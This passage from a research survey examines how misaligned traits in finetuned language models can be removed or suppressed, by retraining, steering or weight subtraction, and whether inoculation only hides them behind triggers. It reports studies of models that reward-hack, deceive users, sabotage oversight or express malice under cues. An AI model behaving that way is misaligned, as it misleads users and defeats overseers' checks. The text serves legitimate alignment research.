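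The result supports using inoculation when a developer expects reward hacking and has not yet started training. It doesn't show that inoculation would repair a model that already hacks, and there is little reason to expect it would, since prompts had only a weak effect on existing malice.

A narrow test can miss misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but on other tests it deceived users more, made up more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. The main test alone therefore could not have shown whether further training had removed these behaviors.

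Good examples can reduce reward hacking itself. Epifano finetuned Qwen2.5-14B on demonstrations of hacking mixed with harmless data, which raised its hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Replacing a quarter of the demonstrations with honest solutions lowered the score by 21 points, while simply deleting that quarter made almost no difference. Again, these changes to the data came before the model had learned to hack. The results support using honest solutions to repair a model that already hacks, but the experiment did not test this.

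### How does this compare with preventative steering?

We cannot tell from these results whether repair or steering removes more of a trait, because they come from different models, traits and measures. Steering left one Qwen model with an average malice score of 2.1, while Epifano's corrections left another with 2.4% of its answers misaligned.

No study directly compares further training on good examples with defensive training, although most of the material for a comparison exists. Grant and colleagues have a "Normal" dataset with harmless answers to the kind of questions in their malicious datasets. They trained the clean model on it, and this caused no malice. One could train three copies of their malicious model, one on the Normal answers, one on malicious answers with steering, and one on malicious answers without a defence. The first two should receive the same number of training steps.

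Good examples would probably do well in such a test, since they show the model directly what to do instead. Steering has the advantage when the only available data contain both the trait and something the developer wants to keep. A fair comparison would therefore include a useful skill that appears only in the bad data, and measure how much of it each method preserves. The next step would be to train the repaired models and the clean model on malicious answers without a defence, to see which picks up the trait first.

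## Can the trait be subtracted from activations or weights?

Retraining on good examples takes suitable data and many small steps. If a trait corresponds to a direction in the model's activations or weights, a developer could instead subtract that direction in a single edit. In the few experiments on finetuned models, subtraction usually reduced the trait, but it either left at least half of it or also removed knowledge the model was meant to keep.

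### Three operations

The simplest operation subtracts a persona vector v, the average difference in activations between answers with and without the trait, while the model is in use:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the subtraction, which the software performs for every token at one or more layers. The weights don't change, so the trait returns whenever someone runs the model without this extra code. The subtraction adds almost no running time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports about 61 milliseconds per token on a 70-billion-parameter model both with and without steering.

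A developer can also project the trait direction out of the activations. With u as a vector of length 1 along that direction, this is the same formula as for blocking a direction during training, but applied to a finished model:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, while projection removes each activation's entire component along the trait direction u. For example, undefended malicious training moved Qwen's activations an average of 5.7 units along the malice direction. Subtracting 5.7 units from every activation would restore the average, but tokens that had moved less would end up below their original values. Projection would set the component to zero for every token, but it may not be zero in the clean model.

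Projection can become part of the weights, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* Each layer writes to the residual stream by multiplying some vector z by a weight matrix W. Projecting u out of the result gives

Wz − u(uᵀWz) = (W − uuᵀW)z

so the developer can replace W with W − uuᵀW in every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The model itself has then changed, and no extra code has to run. Putting a factor between 0 and 1 in front of uuᵀW weakens the direction instead of removing it. Subtracting αv does not fit into W in this way because αv doesn't depend on z, though a developer could store it as an additional bias term.

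The third operation works on weights from the start. The developer finetunes a copy of the clean model on data that show the trait, and takes the difference between its weights and the clean weights θ₀:

τ = θ_trait − θ₀

Researchers call τ a task vector. Subtracting it from a model with weights θ gives

θ′ = θ − λτ

where λ sets the strength. This also changes the model permanently and leaves nothing to run alongside it. If θ is the same model that supplied τ, subtracting all of τ just returns the clean model, so the method is only worth using when θ has also learned something that the owner wants to keep.

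### Why does the sign change during training?

Steering at inference subtracts the persona vector, whereas preventative steering adds it during training. At inference the weights are fixed, so subtracting αv lowers the activations along the trait direction and the weights can't adjust to offset it. During training, the weights do adjust to the added vector.

Suppose that the training answers fit best when the activation at the steered layer is h_data. Undefended training moves the model's own activation h to that value. With the vector added, training moves h until

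h + εv = h_data

and the model's own activation is therefore

h = h_data − εv

When the developer removes the vector, h is lower by εv than it would be after undefended training. In this idealised case, adding εv during training has the same effect on h as subtracting εv from the finished model.

Subtracting the vector during training should do the opposite and leave h at h_data + εv. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) saw something like this when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction while finetuning it on bad data. Broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. They had only one run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

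### What does subtraction at use cost?

*Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compared the two kinds of steering in the experiment that taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new facts. It used strengths that had the same effect on the trait, with both methods bringing the hallucination score back to the clean level.

Subtracting the trait while the model was in use required a strength of 2.0 and cut accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37%. Steering during training required a strength of 1.25 and left accuracy at 79%. The model could answer about 6% of the questions before training, so the gain from training was roughly two thirds smaller with subtraction and about one sixth smaller with steering during training. Subtraction also lowered MMLU scores substantially, while steering during training preserved them.

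Steering during training did better in the comparison, but it was used to protect a clean model, while subtraction was applied to a model that finetuning had already changed. The result doesn't show what side effects steering would have during a second round of training.

It is also unclear why subtraction did so much damage. A finetuned model may express the trait partly through directions other than v, so the developer has to subtract more of v to compensate. This would fit Grant and colleagues' finding that a model can learn malice even when the push along the malice vector is zero. Alternatively, if the hallucination vector partly represents whether the model answers at all, subtracting it could make the model decline questions about facts it had learned correctly. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately would help distinguish these explanations.

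The number of layers steered may matter too. Chen and Arditi subtracted vectors at every layer. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), steering a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B barely changed MMLU scores, but excessive suppression made answers less coherent. A multiple-choice test like MMLU can therefore miss damage to longer answers.

Tang and colleagues applied subtraction at use to the original models, not to finetuned ones, so their experiment does not test whether it can remove a strongly trained trait. The original models scored between 4 and 34 for sycophancy and hallucination, and subtraction at a strength of 3 brought both scores below 6 on all three models. Finetuning without steering raised the scores to between 89 and 100, while models steered during training scored between 27.9 and 94.6. Because the two methods faced such different levels of the trait, the lower scores after subtraction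 don't show that it works better than steering during training. Subtraction also lowered Llama's coherence to 40 under hallucination steering.

A fairer comparison of steering during training with subtraction during inference could use a model from the Grant study that was already very malicious before its second round of training. When Grant and colleagues continued training this model with steering, its malice score ended between 8.9 points (ε = 0.5) and 88.4 points (ε = 9) lower than after continued training without steering. One could subtract the malice vector from the same starting model during inference, at strengths that give the same malice scores, and then compare the two methods on coherence, MMLU and a harmless skill learned from the malicious data.

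### Do misaligned models share one direction?

Researchers can find a direction for emergent misalignment by comparing the finetuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that models misaligned by different datasets share such a direction. Most pairs of directions they extracted had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and a single direction could both remove misalignment and induce it. If this holds generally, a developer could use a direction from one finetuned copy of a base model to repair another, without knowing which data caused the misalignment.

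*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides further evidence for a shared direction. It examined three copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct finetuned on data containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and bad advice on extreme sports. Finetuning shifted the activations of all three in nearly the same way, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

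But removing a direction found in one misaligned model does not always reduce misalignment in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finetuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice and, separately, on insecure code. Projecting the medical model's own direction out of its activations reduced its misalignment, but projecting out the insecure-code model's direction significantly increased it. The study also found that switching training data between advice and coding formats changed how misaligned a model became, so the high similarity among the three Qwen models may be partly because they were all trained on advice.

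*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. At three locations that the finetuned models had in common, one model's activations could partly substitute for another's. This also suggests that the models share some mechanisms but are not interchangeable.

Even a direction that matters for learning the trait may account for only part of its later expression. In the study of the persona subspace, projecting the subspace out throughout finetuning prevented all measured misalignment. Projecting it out of an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while projecting out a random subspace removed essentially none. The remaining misalignment may use other directions, or projection may be a weaker operation when applied at inference. The experiment does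 not distinguish between these explanations.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

Subtracting the same vector from every token's activations disturbs harmless tokens as much as malicious ones. Herbster and colleagues tried to avoid this by first checking where each activation lies. They added a vector for honesty, which is equivalent to subtracting one for dishonesty.

With u as the honesty direction, the position of a token's activation is ρ = h · u. A simple classifier, trained on honest and dishonest answers, supplies a boundary m. If ρ is at least m, the method leaves the activation alone. If it is lower, one version moves the activation to a fixed target s:

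h′ = h + (s − ρ)u

The other version reflects it across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u

With α = 1, an activation that was 3 units below the boundary ends up 3 units above it. The researchers used α = 4 for honesty, which moves the same activation to 21 units above. Activations just below the boundary still move very little.

Most of the bad behaviour in this study came from malicious system prompts rather than finetuning. For example, one prompt told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to hide a mistake from the affected user. The prompt lowered the model's honesty score from 93 to 24. Steering raised it to 62 with reflection, 77 with the fixed target and 75 with uniform steering. Results were similar for Qwen3.6-27B.

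These results may overstate how well steering removes a trained trait. The researchers steered the tokens of both the prompt and the answer. When they steered only the answer, honesty rose to just between 38 and 42. They suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer, but a model finetuned to have the trait has no such instruction.

Herbster and colleagues tested one finetuned model, a copy of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. They steered it with the honesty vector from the original model. One of their tests, MASK, measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

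| Llama-3.3-70B | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment (0–100) | Honest answers on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After finetuning | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Steered to a fixed target | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Steered by reflection | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering removed 41% of the misaligned answers with the fixed target and 49% with reflection. It also made the finetuned model more honest than the original, so steering harder might not remove the rest of the misalignment. A vector for malice or for misalignment in general might do better, since a model can be honest and still give harmful advice. The experiment shows that a vector from the clean model can still work after finetuning. This is useful because a model trained into the trait may rarely give the good answers needed to compute such a vector.

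The researchers measured the loss of general knowledge in the original model, not the misaligned one. Without steering, Llama scored 82.2 on MMLU. Honesty steering lowered this to 78.9 with reflection and 65.8 with the fixed target, while uniform steering lowered it by about 13 points. The fixed target reduced the score so much because many neutral tokens in Llama also lie below the honesty boundary, and the method moved them all the way to the target. Checking each token therefore protects ability only if ordinary text lies above the boundary.

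Uniform steering towards compassion also made Llama increasingly repetitive in long conversations with distressed users. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns, but stayed stable with reflection.

### Does subtracting weights work better?

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the weight-subtraction method. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, the researchers finetuned a copy on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, stayed within 0.5 points of the original model's. Finetuning on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures.

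This removed an existing tendency, but a weak one that the model had picked up in its original training. Fewer than one in twenty outputs were toxic at the start. Removing malice from a model finetuned until it scores above 90 for that trait is much harder.

Subtraction worked less well in later work on a larger model. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), researchers finetuned Llama-2-7B on toxic text and subtracted the resulting weight change, called a task vector, from the original model. This could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers then compared the toxic task vector with those of seven other models, finetuned on material such as physics books and instructions, and removed from it what the vectors had in common. Subtracting only the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tests.

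A little algebra shows why the common part causes trouble. Suppose that finetuning on mixed data adds a skill s and malice m to the clean weights, giving θ₀ + s + m. A separate run on purely malicious data adds m, but also some general change g, such as a new answer format. The task vector is then m + g, and subtracting it leaves

θ₀ + s + m − (m + g) = θ₀ + s − g

The subtraction removes the malice and keeps the skill, but it also removes g, which may include abilities the model had before. A larger λ increases this loss of g. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting too much can harm general abilities, and that the effects may differ between demographic groups.

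Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger proposed in 2025, finetunes two copies of a model, one to show a behaviour and one to show its opposite. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels the changes they share, much as computing a persona vector cancels what malicious and helpful answers have in common.

Both approaches assume that weight changes add up, so that m has the same effect in one model as in another. The study of the persona subspace gives some reason to doubt this. It added together the weight changes from four models, each finetuned on bad data from a different domain. Three of the four changes each raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the sum did.

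The same study also tried more selective edits on misaligned models. One edit subtracted only the part of the weight change that lay in the persona subspace. This part was 0.3% of the whole change, and removing it didn't reduce broad misalignment. Another edit projected the subspace out of the weights. The study then added the persona direction back to the activations in increasing doses, and the edited model became misaligned at the same dose as the unedited one.

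These failures do not rule out weight editing in general. The edits used a subspace found in activations, which overlaps with the weight directions behind the misalignment only about as much as expected by chance. Finetuning concentrated its changes in a different set of weight directions. Blocking changes along those directions during finetuning reduced misalignment somewhat, but the study did not include edits to them after finetuning.

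### Does an edit last through later finetuning?

An edit built into the weights can stay almost intact while the behaviour it suppressed comes back. Glass and colleagues projected the direction for refusing harmful requests out of the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. They then finetuned every weight on a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. After 1,024 steps, the refusal rate had risen to 61%. Training had undone less than 1% of the edit, so the models were now refusing through a different mechanism.

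Reinforcement learning left the refusal rate at 7%, but it used different data and settings, so this does not show that it is safer for such edits. Glass and colleagues think the outcome depends on how strongly the training opposes the edit. An edit that shortened answers supports this. It kept 73% of its effect on average through the ordinary finetuning, which put less pressure on answer length, but two of the five models lost most or all of the effect.

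Glass and colleagues did not test an edit against malice or any other trait learned through finetuning. But like the models they edited, a trait-trained model could already produce the behaviour before the edit. If further training on data with about one refusal in a thousand answers can restore refusing, a similarly small share of malicious answers might restore malice. They recommend testing the edited behaviour again after any further training, because checking that the edit is still in the weights would not show whether the behaviour had returned.

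## Is the trait gone or only hidden?

Behaviour that an edit suppressed can return after more training, or without it when someone changes the text around a question. A low trait score on ordinary questions therefore has two possible explanations. The model may not have the trait, either because it never learned it or because training erased it. Or it may have the trait but show it only when the context contains certain cues, which is called conditional expression.

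Adding a second number, c, to the toy model shows the difference between a trait that is gone and one that is only hidden. As before, w is the general tendency towards malice. We add c to w only when a cue is present, such as a particular system prompt. The probability of malice is therefore σ(w) without the cue and σ(w + c) with it.

Inoculation puts the cue in every training example, so the loss depends only on w + c, and training pushes both numbers equally. Suppose they move at the same speed until w + c = 4, when the model is malicious 98% of the time with the cue. A clean model starts at w = −4. If the cue has no initial effect, c starts at 0 and each number has to rise by 4. If the cue already makes malice more likely, with c starting at 6, each has to rise by only 1.

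Training to remove a trait can hide it in the same way. Suppose a trait-trained model with w = 4 trains on good examples that all share a feature, such as a chat format, until it is malicious only 2% of the time in that format. The sum of w and c falls by 8, but half of that fall is in c, which only affects behavior in that format. Since w falls only from 4 to 0, the model is still malicious half the time in other formats.

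| Invented example | Before, no cue | Before, with cue | After, no cue | After, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious data, meaningless cue | 2% | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Malicious data, cue that asks for malice | 2% | 88% | 5% | 98% |
| Repair, good examples that share a cue | 98% | 98% | 50% | 2% |

After training with either cue, the model is malicious when the cue appears. Training created that trigger for the meaningless cue, but the clean model already reacted most of the time to the cue that asks for malice. Telling these cases apart requires testing the clean model too.

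### Can an irrelevant prompt hide a trait?

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and nielsrolf (2026) call a trait conditionalised if, after finetuning, it is much stronger when a prompt contains some pattern than across varied prompts without it. They repeated seven published inoculation experiments and added runs with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about honey or a persona who designs perfume. These prompts contain no instruction to show the trait, so any protection they give probably comes from the change in context between training and testing.

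In models trained on insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Training under Qwen's default system prompt and testing under "You are a helpful assistant." also reduced it, compared with using the same prompt for both. But when the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait and made both more common in unrelated conversations.

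The two researchers also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, which are harder for a model to treat as a single cue. This usually restored wanted traits that the fixed prompt had suppressed, but in most experiments the unwanted trait came back too. They conclude that some of the measured benefit of inoculation comes from the change of context, though when the method works well, most of the benefit comes from the meaning of the prompt. They ran each condition only once and could not say how much of the benefit comes from the change of context in general.

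They also describe a case in which the score is low because the model learned very little. If a prompt asks for exactly what the training answers contain, the loss can barely fall, so the model acquires neither the unwanted trait nor the wanted skill.

### Which cues bring a trait back?

Tan and colleagues suggested in their original paper that inoculated models might learn to express a trait only when a trigger is present. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues looked for such triggers after three interventions: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation.

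In one of the mixing experiments, GPT-4o was finetuned on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if the dish contained fish. 20% of the recipes were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of the answers to a question about making quick money "in the maritime industry". The harmful answers extended beyond recipes, but they still depended on the question being related to the sea.

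Inoculation produced less predictable triggers. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then tested it under prompts that did not ask for anything harmful. It gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI", and gave more of them when the prompt encouraged it to offend people who are politically correct. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a copy trained on secure code misbehaved under these prompts, so the training on insecure code caused the reaction.

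A prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can also bring the trait back. In another experiment, 90 training examples contained details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and all of them used an unusual answer format. GPT-4.1 trained without inoculation called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when the question asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated the model with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when the inoculation prompt was restored. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate.

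These results depended heavily on chance and wording. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some training runs never produced the persona and others produced it 90% of the time. With a different inoculation prompt, the trigger was much narrower, and only very similar prompts brought out the persona.

The same kind of leak appears in a variant of inoculation that puts a special "quarantine" token in the training prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), misalignment outside the training subject was 0.17 under the default prompt. It rose to 0.37 when the system prompt mentioned quarantine, 0.33 with the word "simulation" and 0.27 with "sandbox". Varying the wording of the training prompts did not by itself prevent the leak.

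How similar a prompt looks to the inoculation prompt is not the best guide to whether it will act as a trigger. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared activations instead. For a test prompt t, they computed

s(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the activation at the last token before the model starts to answer question q under prompt t, and μ is the average of such activations over the inoculated training examples. A high s(t) means the prompt puts the model in a state close to its state during training.

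On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, s(t) had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for a measure of how similar the two texts are in meaning. For models inoculated against capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for s(t) and −0.24 for the text measure. The text measure may have failed there because a prompt that forbids capitals reads much like one that asks for them.

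A developer could use this measure to choose which prompts to test, but would need access to the model's activations and to the inoculated training examples. The evidence is also only correlational, because Kwon and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the behaviour changed too.

### Is it the training or the prompt?

Kwon and colleagues' inoculated 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious training prompt restored. This increase does not establish that the training hid the trait, because an instruction to be evil can make a clean model misbehave too.

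In an experiment published in August 2026, one researcher finetuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice under different system prompts, then tested them on 41 questions unrelated to medicine. The model finetuned without a system prompt gave misaligned answers 37.4% of the time. With a malicious system prompt during finetuning, the rate was 3.6%, about the same as the clean model's 3.7%. With neutral facts as the system prompt, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all", the rate was 14.3%.

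The researcher then restored each model's training prompt, gave the clean model the same prompt, and asked them all a smaller set of eight questions. A separate score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the answers to medical questions resembled the bad advice in the training data.

| Training prompt | Misaligned, no prompt | Misaligned, prompt restored | Clean model, same prompt | Bad medical advice, no prompt → restored |
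|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious assistant | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% | 0.048 → 0.787 |
| Neutral facts | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% | 0.473 → 0.772 |

The jump from 0.0% to 36.8% is no evidence that the training had hidden any broad malice, because the clean model misbehaves just as often when it receives the same instruction. For the model trained under neutral facts, the same control supports the conclusion that training did hide the trait. A sentence about mosquitoes has almost no effect on the clean model, so the training must have turned it into a trigger. The sentence "Iceland has many mosquitoes everywhere" was an equally effective trigger, as were facts about Venus and pianos that were not in the training data.

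The medical advice gives better evidence that inoculation can hide what a model learned. The inoculated model seemed to have learned none of the bad advice when tested without the prompt, but with it the model scored 0.787, slightly above the undefended model's 0.765. Some of this rise may come from the instruction alone, and a score for the clean model under the malicious prompt would show how much. The neutral facts also brought the advice back to nearly the undefended level, and that result is much less open to this doubt.

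The researcher also found an internal direction that separated the misaligned model from the clean one, and removing it cut misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%. Restoring the defended models' training prompts moved them about halfway along this direction from a model trained on correct medical advice towards the misaligned one. But training on correct advice had already moved a model 61% of the way from the clean model to the misaligned one, so much of the difference along this direction reflects medical training rather than misalignment.

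This is one person's forum post, about one base model and one dataset. The researcher preregistered the comparison with the clean model, but added the measurements of restored medical advice and the tests on new facts after seeing the first results. The finding that the malicious prompt creates no new trigger also needs repeating on other models. Dubiński and colleagues found harmless prompts that triggered the trait in inoculated GPT-4.1, and this experiment tried only a few such prompts on Qwen.

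### Why did arbitrary cues not protect Qwen from malice?

Random prompts and vectors barely protected the clean Qwen model in the Grant study, which is evidence against the idea that models readily tie a trait to any cue. But Grant and colleagues also found signs of conditional expression when they changed the system prompt used for testing.

In their main experiments, the system prompt was "You are an LLM chatbot." during both training and testing. Only the vector or the inoculation prompt disappeared at the end. Testing the same models under Qwen's default system prompt gave much lower scores for the defended ones:

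| Training on the Heavy malicious data | Malice, training system prompt | Malice, Qwen's default prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 33.3 | 4.8 |
| Bank of three prompts | 31.6 | 1.2 |

The undefended model is malicious in almost every setting. With either defence, most of the remaining malice depends on a short, harmless system prompt that happened to be present in training. Someone who tested only under the default prompt would have concluded that both defended models were rarely malicious, but a customer whose system prompt resembled the one from training might see the higher rate.

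This choice of test prompt explains part of the disagreement. Many inoculation studies replace the system prompt after training, which makes the model more likely to appear free of the trait. When Grant and colleagues did the same, malice fell by an average of 51.1 points in models trained with requests for sycophancy. It fell by only 5.3 points in models trained with a random vector, about as much as in the undefended model. A prompt that targets the wrong trait can therefore look like a good defence if the test context also changes.

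The number of prompts matters too. A single fixed prompt is a more consistent cue than a bank of prompts or a set of paraphrases. In the experiment with bad medical advice, misalignment was 3.6% with one malicious sentence as the prompt and 16.7% with 2,500 paraphrases of it. Grant and colleagues also got much better protection from one prompt than from three. If part of this advantage comes from tying the trait to the prompt, the models with the best inoculation scores most need testing for hidden traits.

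Their reruns with other training recipes show how much a result can depend on such details. They inoculated Qwen against Spanish while training it on Spanish answers in capitals, and measured how much of the capitalisation survived:

| Training answers | Recipe | Capitals kept |
|---|---|---|
| Translated into Spanish | Loss on all tokens | 35% |
| Translated into Spanish | Loss on the answer only | 92% |
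| Translated into Spanish | Tan and colleagues' full recipe | 98% |
| Written in Spanish by the model | Loss on all tokens | 3% |
| Written in Spanish by the model | Tan and colleagues' full recipe | 58% |

Training time matters here too. With one request for sycophancy, the model showed only 6% as much malice as the undefended model after one pass through the data written in capitals, but 55% as much after three passes.

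Recipe and training time don't fully explain the results, because neutral prompts and random facts left at least 92% of the malice in every version that Grant and colleagues tried. The kind of trait may explain the rest. Their data showed malice directly, whereas emergent misalignment is a side effect of learning something narrower. One suggestion in the discussion under Riché and nielsrolf's post was that irrelevant cues suppress such side effects first. The medical experiment fits this, since neutral facts left about 62% of the bad medical advice but only 38% of the broad misalignment. But Riché and nielsrolf found that irrelevant prompts could also suppress traits that the training answers showed directly, such as playfulness.

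### Can training make the triggers narrower?

Inoculation gives the model no example of how to behave without the inoculation prompt. The training data therefore fit a model that is malicious only under that exact prompt equally well as one that is malicious under any prompt resembling it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues use the term leakage for an unwanted trait that appears under prompts that don't ask for it. Their remedy, stratified inoculation, adds the missing examples:

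1. A classifier picks out training examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait. All other examples get the usual inoculation prompt.
2. The safe examples get varied prompts instead. Some are neutral or irrelevant, and others contradict the inoculation prompt.
3. If there are few safe examples, the developer repeats them until they fill a larger share of the training set.

The researchers tested this on five mixtures of a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as French answers in capital letters. In the main version, safe examples made up 5% of the data, and repeating them raised their share to 25%. On average, the resulting models leaked as little as models trained only on safe examples, and they kept more of the wanted trait than models trained with ordinary inoculation. Giving all safe examples the same neutral prompt reduced leakage less, so the variety of prompts helped, including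 with kinds of prompt that the safe examples had not included.

Repeating safe examples reduced leakage even when only 1% of the data were distinct safe examples. It did not reliably strengthen the wanted trait, however, so it could not replace variety in the examples. Leakage rose steadily as the classifier put more bad examples in the safe group, while inoculating safe examples by mistake did little harm. Inoculating an example is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure about it.

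The exact inoculation prompt still triggers the trait, by design. Pairing some safe answers with that prompt weakens the trigger. The developer can also add a password to the prompt in the bad examples and wrong passwords in some of the safe ones. The trait then depends mainly on the right password, which the developer can block during use. Neither method erases the trait, and a password offers no protection once someone else can run the model without the block.

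These experiments started from models without the trait, but the method may be better than ordinary inoculation at removing a trait that a model already has. Its safe examples show good behavior, so training on them should reduce the trait in the contexts they cover. A test would need a control trained on the same safe examples without inoculation, since the examples alone might account for the entire reduction.

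How readily a prompt brings the trait back also depends on which model wrote the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself under the inoculation prompt, restoring that prompt produced misaligned responses 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Harmless and opposite prompts had no measurable effect on the model trained on its own answers. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

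Adding written reasoning to the training answers further reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. With the restored prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time without the reasoning in training and 3.1% with it. The researchers suggest that the reasoning acts as a longer inoculation prompt, because it states a harmless purpose for each wrong answer. But when they deleted the reasoning text and kept the empty markers around it, the rate was still only 6.3%, so part of the improvement may come from the format or from differences in the answers.

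### When the trait falls but the answer is still wrong

A model can lose a trait without learning what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference site, examines this with greatest-common-divisor problems in which a user proposes a false answer. The model should reject that answer and give the right one.

The researchers tried 16 inoculation prompts in two positions, with four training runs each. Prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement with the false answer by 20.9 percentage points on average, and one reduced it by 55.3 points. But under every condition, models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's false result or reasoning.

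This would have looked like success if the test had measured only agreement. The opposite of malice is easier to produce, because most harmless answers to a personal question are acceptable. The opposite of sycophancy or hallucination requires knowledge or calculation that the defence doesn't supply. Experiments that try to remove these two traits should therefore measure how often the model answers correctly as well as how often it shows the trait, and report refusals separately.

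### Tests for a hidden trait

No single test separates a missing trait from a hidden one, but several together can narrow the possibilities.

- *No training prompt or vector.* This shows how the model behaves in ordinary use. A high score proves that the trait is still there. A low score fits both stories, and testing under several ordinary system prompts makes it more informative.
- *The training prompt restored.* If the trait returns, the model can still produce it. This doesn't show that the training hid it, because the prompt may have the same effect on any model. If the trait stays away, other cues may still work.
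- *Similar and opposite prompts.* A trait that returns under a harmless or contradictory prompt has a trigger that users could hit by accident. Failing to find one proves little, because nobody can try every prompt, and the best cues may come from training data that the tester has never seen.
- *The untrained model under the same prompts.* This separates what training did from what the prompt does. Where the clean model also misbehaves strongly, as with an instruction to be evil, the comparison may be too blunt to reveal a small hidden effect.
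- *Internal measurements.* Activations can show that a cue puts the model back into its training state even when the answers look harmless. But a direction may mix the trait with the subject of the training data, and a model can carry the trait along directions that nobody measured.
- *Brief retraining.* Comparing how fast the repaired and clean models relearn the trait can expose leftovers that no prompt brings out. But equal speed doesn't rule out a trigger that the retraining data never touched.

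None of these studies appears to have run every test on the list on a trait that preventative steering removed. Grant and colleagues ran the first test and also scored their removal runs under Qwen's default system prompt, which shows whether the reduction carries over to another ordinary context, but not whether a cue can bring the malice back. The activations and gradients they report for steered models after training come from a model that did not have the trait before training. Dubiński and colleagues did not study steering, and Tang and colleagues ran their refusal tests on steering only as prevention.

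Restoring the vector needs particular care because a steered model learned to give malicious answers with the vector present, so it should do so again when the vector returns. The vector can also make a clean model malicious. Testing both models at increasing doses, as in the study of the persona subspace, would compare them more fairly. The medical experiment was meant to include a test of this kind with the misalignment direction, but the answers became incoherent before the defended models were misaligned half the time.

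It is more practical to start with text cues. Grant and colleagues' steered model, whose trait score fell from 34.3 to 2.1 in the second round of training, could be asked the same questions under its training system prompt, close variants of that prompt, requests for malice, and prompts that forbid malice. The clean model and the model from before the second round should be tested in the same way. If the steered model is more malicious than the clean one under only some of these prompts, steering has hidden part of the trait.
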